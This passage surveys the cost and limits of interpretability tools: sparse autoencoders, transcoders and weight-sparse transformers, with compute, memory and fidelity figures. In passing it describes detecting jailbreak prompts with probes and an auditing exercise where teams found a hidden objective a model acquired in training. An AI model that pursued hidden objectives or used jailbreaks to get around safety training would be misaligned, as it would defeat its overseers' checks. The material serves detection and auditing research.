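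Quality rose steeply with buffer size and then levelled off. At 1.28 billion tokens, the 16,000-feature SAE came within 0.005 of the best score with 20 million distinct activations, which cut storage by a factor of 64, from 9.54 TiB to 153 gibibytes (GiB). The 128,000-feature SAE needed 160 million, an eightfold reduction. Quality also levelled off at two other layers, in Qwen3 models up to 8 billion parameters, with other activation functions, and on mathematical text and Python code.

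The buffer grew roughly in proportion to the dictionary, reaching about 1,200 different activations per feature. If that holds for 16.8 million features, the buffer would need about 20 billion activations. Replay would then cut storage only by half for a 40-billion-token run, although it might cut it by a factor of 4 to 14 for a run to convergence, at 75 to 290 billion tokens. These estimates extrapolate the rule more than a hundredfold. Replay looks far better for a set of ordinary dictionaries with 128,000 features per layer, where a buffer of 160 million activations would cut storage for an 8-billion-token run by a factor of 50. The buffer might have to be larger, because the number of activations needed for dictionaries of this size doubled between the two longest training budgets and may not have stopped growing.

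Rare features are a bigger worry. A feature that occurs once in a million tokens has a 37% chance of being absent from a buffer of a million independent samples, and replaying the buffer will not add it. Such a feature barely affects explained variance, but a safety team may care about it more than any other. Koriagin and colleagues found no sharp drop on several interpretability benchmarks at the recommended buffer sizes, but those benchmarks mostly test common concepts, and each setting in the main experiment had only one training run. A stricter tolerance also reduced the saving, to a factor of four in one case.

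Compression reduces the size of each stored activation, not the number stored. Draye and colleagues converted activations to 8-bit integers and then applied a general-purpose compressor, zstd, which cut storage by a factor of up to 3.6 with a reconstruction error of 12.5%. If that figure is a share of variance, the error is far too large, because it is about as large as the error that remains in a good dictionary. If it is a relative distance, the error is only 1.6% of the variance. A team should measure the share of variance lost on its own model before it deletes the original activations.

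### Using fewer bytes per weight

Training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at low precision reduces the GPU memory needed. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a 2026 post from Goodfire, compared eleven ways of storing the weights and optimiser state for SAEs trained on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-3B. With 16-bit weights and 8-bit optimiser state, an SAE with 262,144 features needed 22.5 GiB instead of 49.6 GiB, and each training step ran 1.41 times as fast.

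A second technique, recomputation, discards the encoder's scores and calculates them again in blocks when training needs them. It roughly halved memory use and made each step 31% to 39% slower. With both techniques, an SAE with 1,048,576 features trained on one H100 that also held Gemma 2 2B. That run lasted only 200 steps, and chanind-goodfire measured quality only up to 524,288 features.

The million-feature figure depends on Gemma's width of 2,304. The reference model is seven times as wide, so the same GPU memory would hold only about 147,000 features. For the 16.8-million-feature SAE, using six bytes per weight instead of 16 would reduce the memory needed from 8.8 TB to 3.3 TB, or from 110 H100s to 41. Those six bytes are two for the weight, two for its correction and two for the optimiser state.

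With the main SAE design, standard benchmarks showed no harm from the 8-bit optimiser state, but one showed a small loss with a second design, which nests smaller dictionaries inside a larger one. On unusually large activations, even the main design's reconstruction error on Gemma was 23 times that of full-precision training. These activations occur at the start of every sequence, and the SAEs had not trained on them. Most of the damage came from rounding, which erases updates that are small compared with the gap between two 8-bit values. Stochastic rounding, which goes up or down at random with odds that preserve the average, reduced the error to about twice that of full-precision training and added 1.6% to the time per step.

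Low precision caused a different problem in JumpReLU SAEs, the type Google DeepMind used for both Gemma Scope releases. With otherwise identical settings, the SAE ended up with 17 active features per token in full precision and 70 with 8-bit optimiser state. Keeping full precision for only the learned thresholds seemed to fix this, but chanind-goodfire tested the fix in just one shortened run.

### Doing fewer multiplications

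Skipping the zeros is harder with JumpReLU dictionaries because many features may be active early in training. Draye and colleagues start with ordinary multiplication and switch to a sparse decoder when few enough features are active. The switching point was about 20 active features for a dictionary eight times the model's width and about 100 for one 32 times the width, so wider dictionaries benefit sooner.

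McDougall and colleagues also shortened the training of cross-layer transcoders by starting from trained single-layer dictionaries. They picked features from the earliest layers first and skipped close matches in later ones to avoid filling the new dictionary with duplicates. In a related multi-layer dictionary, the features stayed fairly close to their starting points, which suggests that they were already largely learned during single-layer training, which takes less compute. McDougall and colleagues do not report how much time this saved.

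Training fewer dictionaries would also save money. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) uses a loss that measures reconstruction at several sparsity levels at once. In a test with only 65,536 features, a training step took 10.05 milliseconds, slightly less than the 10.48 of the standard OpenAI code, with the same peak memory. If one such SAE could replace the five or so that Google trained at each site for different sparsity levels, it would cut that part of the bill by a factor of about five.

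Once the software skips the zeros, the encoder accounts for most of the dictionary's remaining computation. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) divides the dictionary into smaller "expert" SAEs and trains a router to send each activation to one of them. With eight experts, the encoder scores only an eighth of the features for each activation. On GPT-2 small, Switch SAEs often matched an ordinary SAE's error while using about a tenth of the compute.

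Switch SAEs save compute but use more memory for weights because they need more features. Several experts have to learn the same common features, and between 5% and 10% of features had a near-duplicate. With the total number of features held fixed, the loss of quality was small on the residual stream, including in one test on Gemma 2 2B, but larger on attention and MLP outputs. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) is more critical and reports that Switch SAEs often do no better than standard ones because their experts overlap so much. It proposes activating two or more experts and choosing the strongest features across all of them, which loses some of the compute saving.

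*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes the encoder smaller. The encoder scores short lists of components and builds each feature from a pair, so that a feature is active only if both its components are. The paper tests this only on mid-sized models and acknowledges a trade-off with reconstruction quality.

### Combining the savings

The table below shows the main savings applied one after another to one layer of the reference model, with 16.8 million features and 40 billion training tokens. Memory figures exclude the encoder's scores, and a dash means no change.

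| Step | Chip time | GPU memory | Disk | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense training | $330,000 | 8.8 TB | 1.3 PB | — |
| Skip the zeros | $110,000 | — | — | GPT-4 |
| 16-bit weights, 8-bit optimiser state | — | 3.3 TB | — | Qwen2.5-3B |
| Replay a 20-billion buffer | $77,000 | — | 0.7 PB | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B |
| Compress the activations | — | — | 0.2 PB at best | Llama 3.2 1B |
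| Route to one of eight experts | $38,000 | — | — | Gemma 2 2B |

Only for sparse routines and sharding is there direct evidence from a model of GPT-4's class. Goodfire's run on Kimi K2 shows that collecting and storing activations works at a trillion parameters, but it did not test replay or low-precision training. The last four rows are extrapolations from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the final row also assumes that a lab accepts slightly worse reconstruction.

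The savings from replay and compression should multiply, since replay reduces the number of activations and compression reduces their size. The savings from low precision and recomputation do multiply in chanind-goodfire's measurements. Those from skipping zeros and routing also multiply, because routing shrinks the one large multiplication that the sparse routines leave. The savings from routing and a factorised encoder overlap, since both shrink that multiplication. Recomputation also saves less memory in a routed dictionary, which has fewer scores to store.

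Each cut to the dictionary's arithmetic also leaves less for the next one to save. With the sparse routines, running the reference model takes 58% of the compute. After all the steps in the table, it takes about 85%, even though replay has halved the compute needed to run the model. A better dictionary design can then save very little, and the remaining options are to run the model on fewer tokens or to use each run for more layers.

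## What is lost when a dictionary stands in for the model

A dictionary that is only applied to a copy of the activations does not affect the model's performance. Users get worse predictions only if the dictionary replaces part of the model, so that the later layers receive its reconstruction instead of the original activations.

Labs rarely need to replace a model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction. Even to change the model's behaviour, an engineer can split an activation into the reconstruction and the leftover error, edit one feature in the reconstruction, and add the error back unchanged. A lab would have to serve the model through its dictionary only if it wanted to be sure that nothing outside the listed features affected the output. In most budgets, the fidelity loss therefore limits how much explanation a lab gets for its other spending, rather than adding a separate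 cost.

### Three measures of fidelity

The simplest measure, explained variance, compares the reconstruction x̂ with the activation *x*:

```
explained variance  =  1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²
```

Here x̄ is the average activation and E means the average over tokens. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The score doesn't depend on how the model uses the activation, so an error that doesn't affect the model's answer counts as much as an equally large one that does.

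The other two measures look at predictions. Researchers put the reconstruction into the model and record the rise in its loss, the standard score for how badly it predicts the next token. The rise is hard to judge on its own, so many papers convert it into the fraction of loss recovered. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual formula:

```
loss recovered  =  (CE_zero − CE_recon) / (CE_zero − CE_clean)
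```

CE_clean is the loss of the unmodified model, CE_recon is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and CE_zero is the loss when zeros replace the activation. Even a poor reconstruction does far better than the zero baseline, because zeroing the residual stream erases nearly everything the model has computed so far. In one comparison in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an SAE recovered 99.5% of the loss after training on 5 million tokens and only 99.7% after 500 million. The SAEs in that comparison also had well over a thousand features active per token, which makes reconstruction easier.

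Gao and colleagues proposed a third measure, the pretraining compute a model would need to match the loss of the original model running on the SAE's reconstruction. Their 16-million-feature SAE on GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss, but with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

A hypothetical example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, and zeroing its activations raises the loss to 12. A dictionary that recovers 98.2% of that gap leaves a loss of 2.18. The remaining 0.18 is small compared with 10, but a large model's loss falls so slowly with scale that removing 0.18 might well take ten times the compute.

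If the reference model suffered the same proportional loss, a lab that served it through the dictionary would have paid $72 million for predictions only as good as a $7 million model's. This estimate is for a reconstruction at one layer. Replacing several layers at once would probably be worse, because each reconstruction would start from activations that the previous one had distorted.

The compute-equivalent measure is the most informative of the three for a buyer, but two models with the same average loss can have different abilities. The measure also becomes stricter as models grow, because the loss curve flattens and the same rise in loss corresponds to a larger factor of compute.

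OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4*, which announced the GPT-4 result in June 2024, suggested that fully mapping a frontier model's concepts might take billions or trillions of features. A dictionary with a billion features would have 33 trillion weights at a single layer of the reference model.

### What later dictionaries leave unexplained

The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. Later figures come mostly from much smaller models, and some look better than they are.

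In many language models, a few of the numbers in an activation become enormous at a few positions, often the start of a text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that, because of these outliers, 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models lay along a single direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, so its score counts nearly all the variance as explained. If the direction holds a share *w* of the variance, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − *w*) times the reported unexplained share. In the worst case, SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

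Delisle and Tan also tested public dictionaries, including the Llama Scope and Qwen Scope suites, which are similar to Gemma Scope. The ranges below cover several layers, sizes and sparsity levels.

| Dictionaries | Model | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Unexplained outside the dominant direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B | 38–121 | 12–29% | 13–30% |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 9B | 35–127 | 15–29% | 15–39% |
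| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 1B | 20–62 | 5–26% | 11–36% |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | 29–35 | 32–42% | 32–44% |
| Qwen Scope, extreme activations left out | Qwen3-8B | up to 50 or 100 | 21–33% | 21–34% |

The newest Google suite is therefore less of an advance than it appears from its total scores. Its 5% comes from an early-layer SAE with about 57 active features, which misses 11% outside the dominant direction. These figures are for a one-billion-parameter model and may not hold for the 27B model. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues find that residual-stream SAEs raise the loss more than those on attention or MLP outputs, even though the unexplained variance is about the same. They also note that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of SAE quality.

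Closing part of the gap takes little compute. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, which reduced the damage to the model's predictions by up to 44% at the same sparsity. McDougall and colleagues gave some of their dictionaries a short final round of training that also penalised changes in the model's predictions, which steers the dictionary towards the features the model uses but takes more compute per token.

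More features and more data may not close the rest. Koriagin and colleagues fitted a formula to their 96 SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B:

```
explained variance  =  0.760 − (dictionary-size term) − (data term)
```

Both terms shrink towards zero as the dictionary and its training data grow, so the fitted ceiling is 76%. The best SAE reached 72%. The joint fit for GPT-4 described earlier implies a similar limit of about 80%, also with 32 active features.

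The ceiling depends on the model, the layer and the sparsity. An SAE with about 100 active features per token reached 76.3% explained variance, slightly above the ceiling for SAEs with 32. A lab can get a better reconstruction by accepting explanations that are three times as long and harder to read. Model size may also matter. With dictionaries of 32,000 features, explained variance levelled off at about 80% on Qwen3-1.7B and 74% on Qwen3-8B.

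### Features that explain nothing new

A dictionary's feature count can overstate what a lab gets for its money, most plainly when many of the features are dead. In the three Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs, the share of dead features was about 2% in the smallest, about 35% in the next and 65% in the largest. Going from 4 million features to 34 million therefore raised the number of live ones only from about 2.7 million to 12 million.

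Gao and colleagues mostly fixed this by changing how they trained the SAE. They started each feature's encoder and decoder pointing the same way, and they added a loss term that trains the strongest dead features to predict the error left by the live ones. Without such measures, up to 90% of features died in their tests. When 65% of features are dead, each live feature costs almost three times as much as it would if all of them worked. In the final GPT-4 SAE, where 7% are dead, each live feature costs about 8% more.

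Live features can also be nearly redundant. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, consider concepts that vary continuously, so that their activations trace a curve or surface instead of a single direction. If the activations form a circle, for example, an SAE can cover it with 4 features, or with 8 or 24 that each respond to a shorter arc. Every subdivision lowers the training loss slightly. Training may therefore add another feature for a common circle instead of one for a rare concept the dictionary still lacks.

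Whether this ruins a large dictionary depends on two rates. Suppose the *i*-th most common concept occurs with a frequency proportional to *i*^−(1+α), and the loss on a curved family falls as *m*^−β when *m* features cover it. If β is smaller than α, the benefit of subdividing a family shrinks more slowly than the benefit of finding rarer concepts. When all families behave this way, a dictionary of *N* features finds a number of concepts proportional to *N*^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, ten times as many features find only 6.3 times as many concepts. In the most extreme simulation, a single common curved family took up so many features that a dictionary of 100 million found only 3 million concepts.

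Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs subdivide concepts this way, since nobody knows the concepts' true frequencies or shapes. In their tests on artificial data, the subdividing stopped early when a concept's strength varied as well as its position on the curve. If real concepts vary like that, the problem may be small. A lab would struggle to spot it from the reconstruction error, which keeps falling smoothly in both cases.

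Artificial data also make it possible to check directly whether an SAE that reconstructs activations well has found the right concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them common ones, while TopK recovered 43%. A safety team may care most about the rare concepts, which those three designs mostly missed.

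Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B and compared them with versions partly fixed at random values. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits to the model.

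The result is less damning than it sounds, because these SAEs could still learn a good deal. A direction can have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point, the limit used here, and still have 36% of its squared length in directions that training chose. But the result shows that a supplier could meet the standard benchmarks with a dictionary that had learned much less than a full training run should teach it.

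Another reason for caution is that an SAE can learn different features when it is retrained from a different random start. Across the models that Delisle and Tan found most affected by outliers, about 47 of the 50 features that mattered most to the model's predictions had no close match after retraining. Leaving out the features that help rebuild the dominant direction largely fixed this importance ranking and required no extra training. Even after the fix, only 44% to 68% of all features had a match in a second run.

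### Whether the explained part is the useful part

An incomplete dictionary could still be worth paying for if it captured what a safety team needs. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this by trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They tested their detectors on kinds of jailbreak that had not appeared in the detectors' training data. The team expected SAEs to help, because a detector restricted to a few readable features should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in that data.

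An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector that used a single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. A detector that used about 20 features fitted the training data and worked on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions, and these did worse on new jailbreaks than probes on the original activations. The variance missing from the reconstructions evidently contained information about harmful intent, which this buyer wanted. The team later gave basic SAE research a lower priority.

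The dictionary is also far more expensive than a linear probe. A probe on the reference model has about 16,000 weights, while the 16.8-million-feature dictionary has 550 billion.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes in conditions where they thought SAEs should have an advantage, such as scarce data, wrong labels and test data unlike the training data. SAE probes did not consistently beat simple methods there either. SAEs also seemed promising for spotting misleading patterns in datasets and poor-quality data, but simple methods gave similar results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers say they repeatedly found an apparent benefit that disappeared once they looked hard for a strong alternative. They also warn that newer SAE designs improved reconstruction without a matching improvement on these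 tasks.

These tests may favour probes. A probe needs labelled examples of a property that someone has already thought of, whereas a dictionary can reveal concepts that nobody was looking for. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that SAEs may be useful for other tasks. Discovery is harder to score, and simple methods compete there too. In one exercise, teams had to find a hidden objective that a model had acquired in training. SAEs helped, but so did searching the training data by meaning, which requires no access to the model's activations.

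Another reply is that a simple method's success mainly shows that the task was easier than it looked. The result removes evidence in favour of SAEs without showing that their features are wrong. This is fair, but it doesn't help anyone justify the expense of SAEs. On this evidence, a lab that already knows which risks it wants to detect should fund probes first, and the case for a large dictionary rests on what researchers might discover with it.

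### Steps that a cross-layer transcoder can skip

Researchers use cross-layer transcoders not only to list a model's concepts but also to trace how it gets from a prompt to an answer. Anthropic's researchers estimated in 2025 that tracing gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes captured only a small part of the mechanism. A trace may also look satisfying but describe steps the model did not take.

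A toy network shows how a dictionary can reproduce a model's outputs but miss a step in its computation. The network takes four inputs, *a* to *d*, and computes whether exactly one of *a* and *b* is true and exactly one of *c* and *d* is true. The first layer checks the two pairs, and the second combines the results. A cross-layer transcoder trained on this network reproduced every output perfectly without activating a single second-layer feature. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table from inputs to answer. In the real network, removing the second layer's only neuron destroys the answer. Ordinary transcoders, trained one per layer, did find the second step.

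The training objective encourages such shortcuts. It penalises active features, but once a feature is active in an early layer, letting it write to later layers adds little or no penalty. With TopK, the extra decoder vectors add none. Other versions penalise the combined length of a feature's decoder vectors, which grows only with the square root of their number if they are equally long. The penalty for writing to 60 layers is then about eight times the penalty for writing to one, while 60 separate features would incur 60 times the penalty. The same property let Ameisen and colleagues merge seven copies of a Copenhagen feature, but the objective does not distinguish a concept that persists through many layers from a calculation that takes many steps.

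The toy network has only 16 possible inputs, so a lookup table for it needs unusually few entries, and one may be less feasible for larger models. The evidence from real models is suggestive but indirect. On GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, whereas transcoders trained separately for each layer had active features spread evenly across layers.

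Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders can also disagree about what a model is doing. Gemma 2 2B can predict "sell" as the next word in the MIT software licence's list of permitted actions. Per-layer transcoders attributed this prediction partly to general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Those features also activated on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls, and suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling". The cross-layer transcoder had no matching features, and its trace looked like pure memorisation. Its account could still be right, since nobody knows the model's true mechanism, but the effect of suppressing the features is evidence against it.

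A lab that pays for circuit tracing should therefore also budget for experiments that switch off the supposed steps in the original model. One proposed remedy, which would also save money, is to let each feature write only to its own layer and the next few. With a limit of five layers in total, a feature in the reference model would need about 6 vectors instead of an average of 61.5, which would cut the dictionary's weights and its dense training compute roughly tenfold. The limit would probably prevent the longest shortcuts, though a feature could still skip steps within its five layers.

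## Building models to be interpretable from the start

A dictionary leaves part of a model unexplained because ordinary training doesn't push the model to compute in units that people can read. Interpretable architectures are trained to use such units, so they need no separate reconstruction, but they lose some ability or speed.

The strictest design comes from OpenAI, where Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models in which as few as one weight in a thousand is nonzero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). In an ordinary model, which researchers call dense, every neuron connects to every number in the residual stream, so training can spread a concept across many neurons without penalty. That is much harder when each neuron has only a few dozen connections.

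### How weight-sparse training works

Each training step first updates all the weights as usual. The program then keeps the same fraction of weights in every matrix, those with the largest absolute values, and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can return because later steps still update it, and a large enough update puts it back above the cut-off. Training therefore determines which connections the model has as well as how strong they are.

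The model starts out dense, and the number of nonzero weights falls steadily over the first half of training (the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models). This gradual reduction improved the results substantially. The team also raised the learning rate as the model became sparser, kept at least four connections for each neuron so that fewer neurons would die, and set about three-quarters of the activations to zero.

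Most of the models have eight layers, a width of 2,048 and a context of only 256 tokens. A standard layout with these dimensions has about 400 million weights, of which the sparsest version would use 400,000. The team trained the models on Python code written by GPT-4 models. Some of the code was made simple and repetitive in the hope that this would make circuits easier to find in small models.

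### Isolating a circuit

A circuit is a small part of a model that can perform one task by itself. To look for circuits, the team wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens, and pruned the model separately for each task. Pruning attaches an on/off switch to every node. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the training text. A second round of training adjusts only the switches, to find the smallest set of nodes that still performs the task to a fixed standard. The search needs a lot of tuning, and the team ran it 256 times for each combination of model and task.

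In the simplest example, the model has to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron activates on any opening quote. Another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote. It copies the second neuron's signal to the last token, where the sign determines which quote the model predicts.

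The two neurons and the attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them.

The team tested its explanation of a second task, deciding whether one or two brackets should close a list. It thought the model tracked nesting by averaging an open-bracket signal over all earlier tokens. A long list should then dilute the average and lead the model to close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. Long lists did cause this error, including in dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the team had found a real mechanism. But the parts involved have about 1,500 connections to the rest of the model, and the team doubted that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task. The team explained three circuits by hand, and each took a researcher about a day.

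Circuits in the sparse model were on average about 16 times smaller across the tasks than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Removing a circuit's few nodes from the full model severely damaged the model's performance on that task.

Pruning may be the weakest step. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication on models trained on simple stories, confirms that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but it also shows that pruning can find a circuit for something the model doesn't do. One test used a nonsense task in which the right next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A pruned model with about 30 nodes got more than 95% of the answers right. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

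In another test, the full model chose the right pronoun 81% of the time when both people in a sentence had the same gender. Many of the pruned circuits almost never did, although they worked on the opposite-gender sentences used for pruning. The replication set switched-off nodes to zero instead of their average values, which made the circuits smaller but may have made the problem worse. With averages, even the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. The criticism applies to pruning, not sparse training itself, but the 16-fold figure depends on pruning and might change with a stricter method.

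### Why the cost multiple is so large

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Running them would require the extra compute for every token a customer used. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, by one of the team, refers to a "terrible cost" and describes the need to pretrain a new model as a downside, which the team accepts because the resulting circuits are so clean.

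Much of the multiple comes from the chips. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on its tensor cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, but only about 60 trillion on everything else. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero and the nonzero weights are scattered at random, a block of 128 by 256 weights contains about 33 of them, so the chip can almost never skip a block and has to process all 32,768 weights to use those 33.

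The alternative is to send only the nonzero weights to the ordinary cores, which are about 16 times slower. In theory, this is faster once fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero, and in practice the team found it faster below 1%. Even then, each useful multiplication takes at least 16 times as long as in a dense model. Nvidia's chips also have a fast mode for matrices with at least two zeros in every group of four weights, but it at most doubles the speed.

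During training, the forward pass and the multiplications that carry the error signal back through the layers can skip the zero weights, but the multiplications that compute the weight corrections can't. The program needs a correction for every weight to decide which weights survive, so a third of the arithmetic stays dense. The optimiser's running averages stay dense too, so training a model that uses only 400,000 of its 400 million weights still requires memory for the averages of all 400 million.

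The gradual start also limits the savings. If the share of nonzero weights falls steadily over the first half of training, it averages about 25% over the whole run. With the dense corrections included, even perfect sparse software would remove only about half of the arithmetic in a training run.

The team thinks research can solve these training problems. A program could choose the surviving weights approximately, or only once every several steps, and then compute fewer corrections. Other optimisers keep less state, although the team's attempts to trim the running averages made training worse. In some experiments, moving from dense to sparse much faster led to a similar final loss. Many neurons also die during training, and better ways of restarting them should help. The team left most of this undone because rewriting the software would have slowed its experiments.

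The wiring problem looks fundamental. A chip built for scattered weights would need extra space to connect any weight in memory to any arithmetic unit, so it would fit fewer units than a chip built for solid blocks. The team concludes that weight-sparse models can't match the hardware efficiency of dense ones and are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities. The team doesn't say how much of the multiple comes from hardware and how much from sparse models learning less efficiently, so it is hard to tell how far better software could reduce it.

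### Using sparse models to explain dense ones

OpenAI's announcement, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), describes two ways around the inefficiency: extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models, and finding more efficient ways to train models for interpretability.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one and connected the two with bridges. A bridge before each attention block and each MLP translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. In effect, each bridge is an SAE whose features are the sparse model's own activations. The researchers trained the bridges to translate accurately. They also ran hybrids, which start in one model, cross a bridge, and finish in the other, and trained each hybrid to match the dense model's predictions.

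The team tested this on a four-layer dense model. In the sparse model, they changed the signal for a double quote to the one for a single quote, then translated the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar edit had a weaker effect on a second task, in which the model chose between a colon and a new line. These are early results on a very small model, but they suggest that the two models represent the quote type in related ways.

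With bridges, customers don't have to use the sparse model, but the lab still has to train it. The team therefore suggests training a bridged sparse model on only a narrow set of important behaviours, such as deception, refusal or goal-seeking. A lab could use the result in a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe to deploy. The approach would explain only part of the model, and the team did not test it.

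The team would also like to build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, hoping that the same circuit patterns recur in frontier models. GPT-3 took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so a sparse equivalent needing 100 to 1,000 times that compute would cost $65 million to $650 million at the H100 rate. The lower figure is close to the $72 million for the whole reference model. A modern dense model can match GPT-3 with less compute, which would lower the cost, but the multiple comes from far smaller models and could change with size.

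In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoid training a new model by replacing each weight matrix of a finished one with the product of two sparse matrices. Each unit between the two matrices connects to only a few inputs and outputs. They converted all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small this way, then briefly retrained the remaining weights. The converted model's loss was 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model with the same number of nonzero weights that they had trained to be sparse from the start. The conversion used 20.6 million tokens, while the sparse training used 2.9 billion.

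The comparison is somewhat biased toward conversion, because conversion starts from a model that somebody has already paid to train. Both models also kept about a third of their weights, whereas OpenAI's sparsest models kept about a thousandth. The converted model's circuits were about as small as the sparse-trained model's on two tasks and worked better on two others. In larger models, up to Qwen3.5-27B, Yan and colleagues replaced only one matrix. They also warn that a unit with few connections may not represent a single concept.

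### Scale and single weights

When OpenAI's team made a model wider but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, its predictions improved and its circuits shrank. More training text does not seem to help interpretability, since it improved the models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger. The team also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, roughly a ten-thousandth of the number in the reference model. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists both this limit and the extra compute as unsolved problems.

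Small circuits for chosen tasks also reveal little about the rest of a model. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) instead asked whether someone could describe a single weight's role across all the training text. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, such as "the previous token is a quotation mark". The best rule had to account for at least three-quarters of the weight's effect and keep doing so on ten new samples of text.

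| Model | Share of nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, trained on code | 15% |
| Second sparse model, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model with the second model's architecture | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps. The abstract of the conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives higher figures, 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which match the paper's results for a single new sample. Still, at least 85% of the surviving weights in the most expensive kind of interpretable model had no short description that held up. The test may be too strict for weights that work only in combination, but it is lenient in accepting a rule for when a weight matters, which doesn't explain what the weight does.

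### Designs with smaller penalties

Other designs constrain the activations and leave the weights dense, so tensor cores can still do most of the computation. An early example is Anthropic's softmax linear unit, from 2022. It multiplies each neuron's input by that input's share in a softmax, a function that gives most of the total to the largest values, so a few neurons suppress the rest. According to Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, it increases the share of neurons that respond to one concept without making the model's predictions worse. But Anthropic's researchers noted that lower activity can hide a neuron's extra meanings without removing them, as Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina point out in *Sparse Transformer* (2026).

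Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina trained a five-layer model of width 256 on children's stories, allowing only the eight most active neurons in each MLP to pass on a signal. The model needed MLPs 32 times its width to match the loss of a dense model whose MLPs are four times the width. Each layer therefore has about 5.7 times as many weights as a layer of the dense model, counting the attention weights. Skipping the inactive neurons' output weights would reduce the forward-pass arithmetic to about three times the dense model's.

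The sparse model's neurons were much easier to describe. Another model wrote a description of each neuron from the text that activated it most, then used the description to predict whether the neuron would activate on new examples. Its accuracy was 87% for the sparse model and 61% for a dense model with the same loss, where guessing would give 50%. A median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce an individual prediction. According to the fitted formula, MLPs need to be only 2.3 times as wide to make up for cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to eight, although nobody has tested this beyond children's stories.

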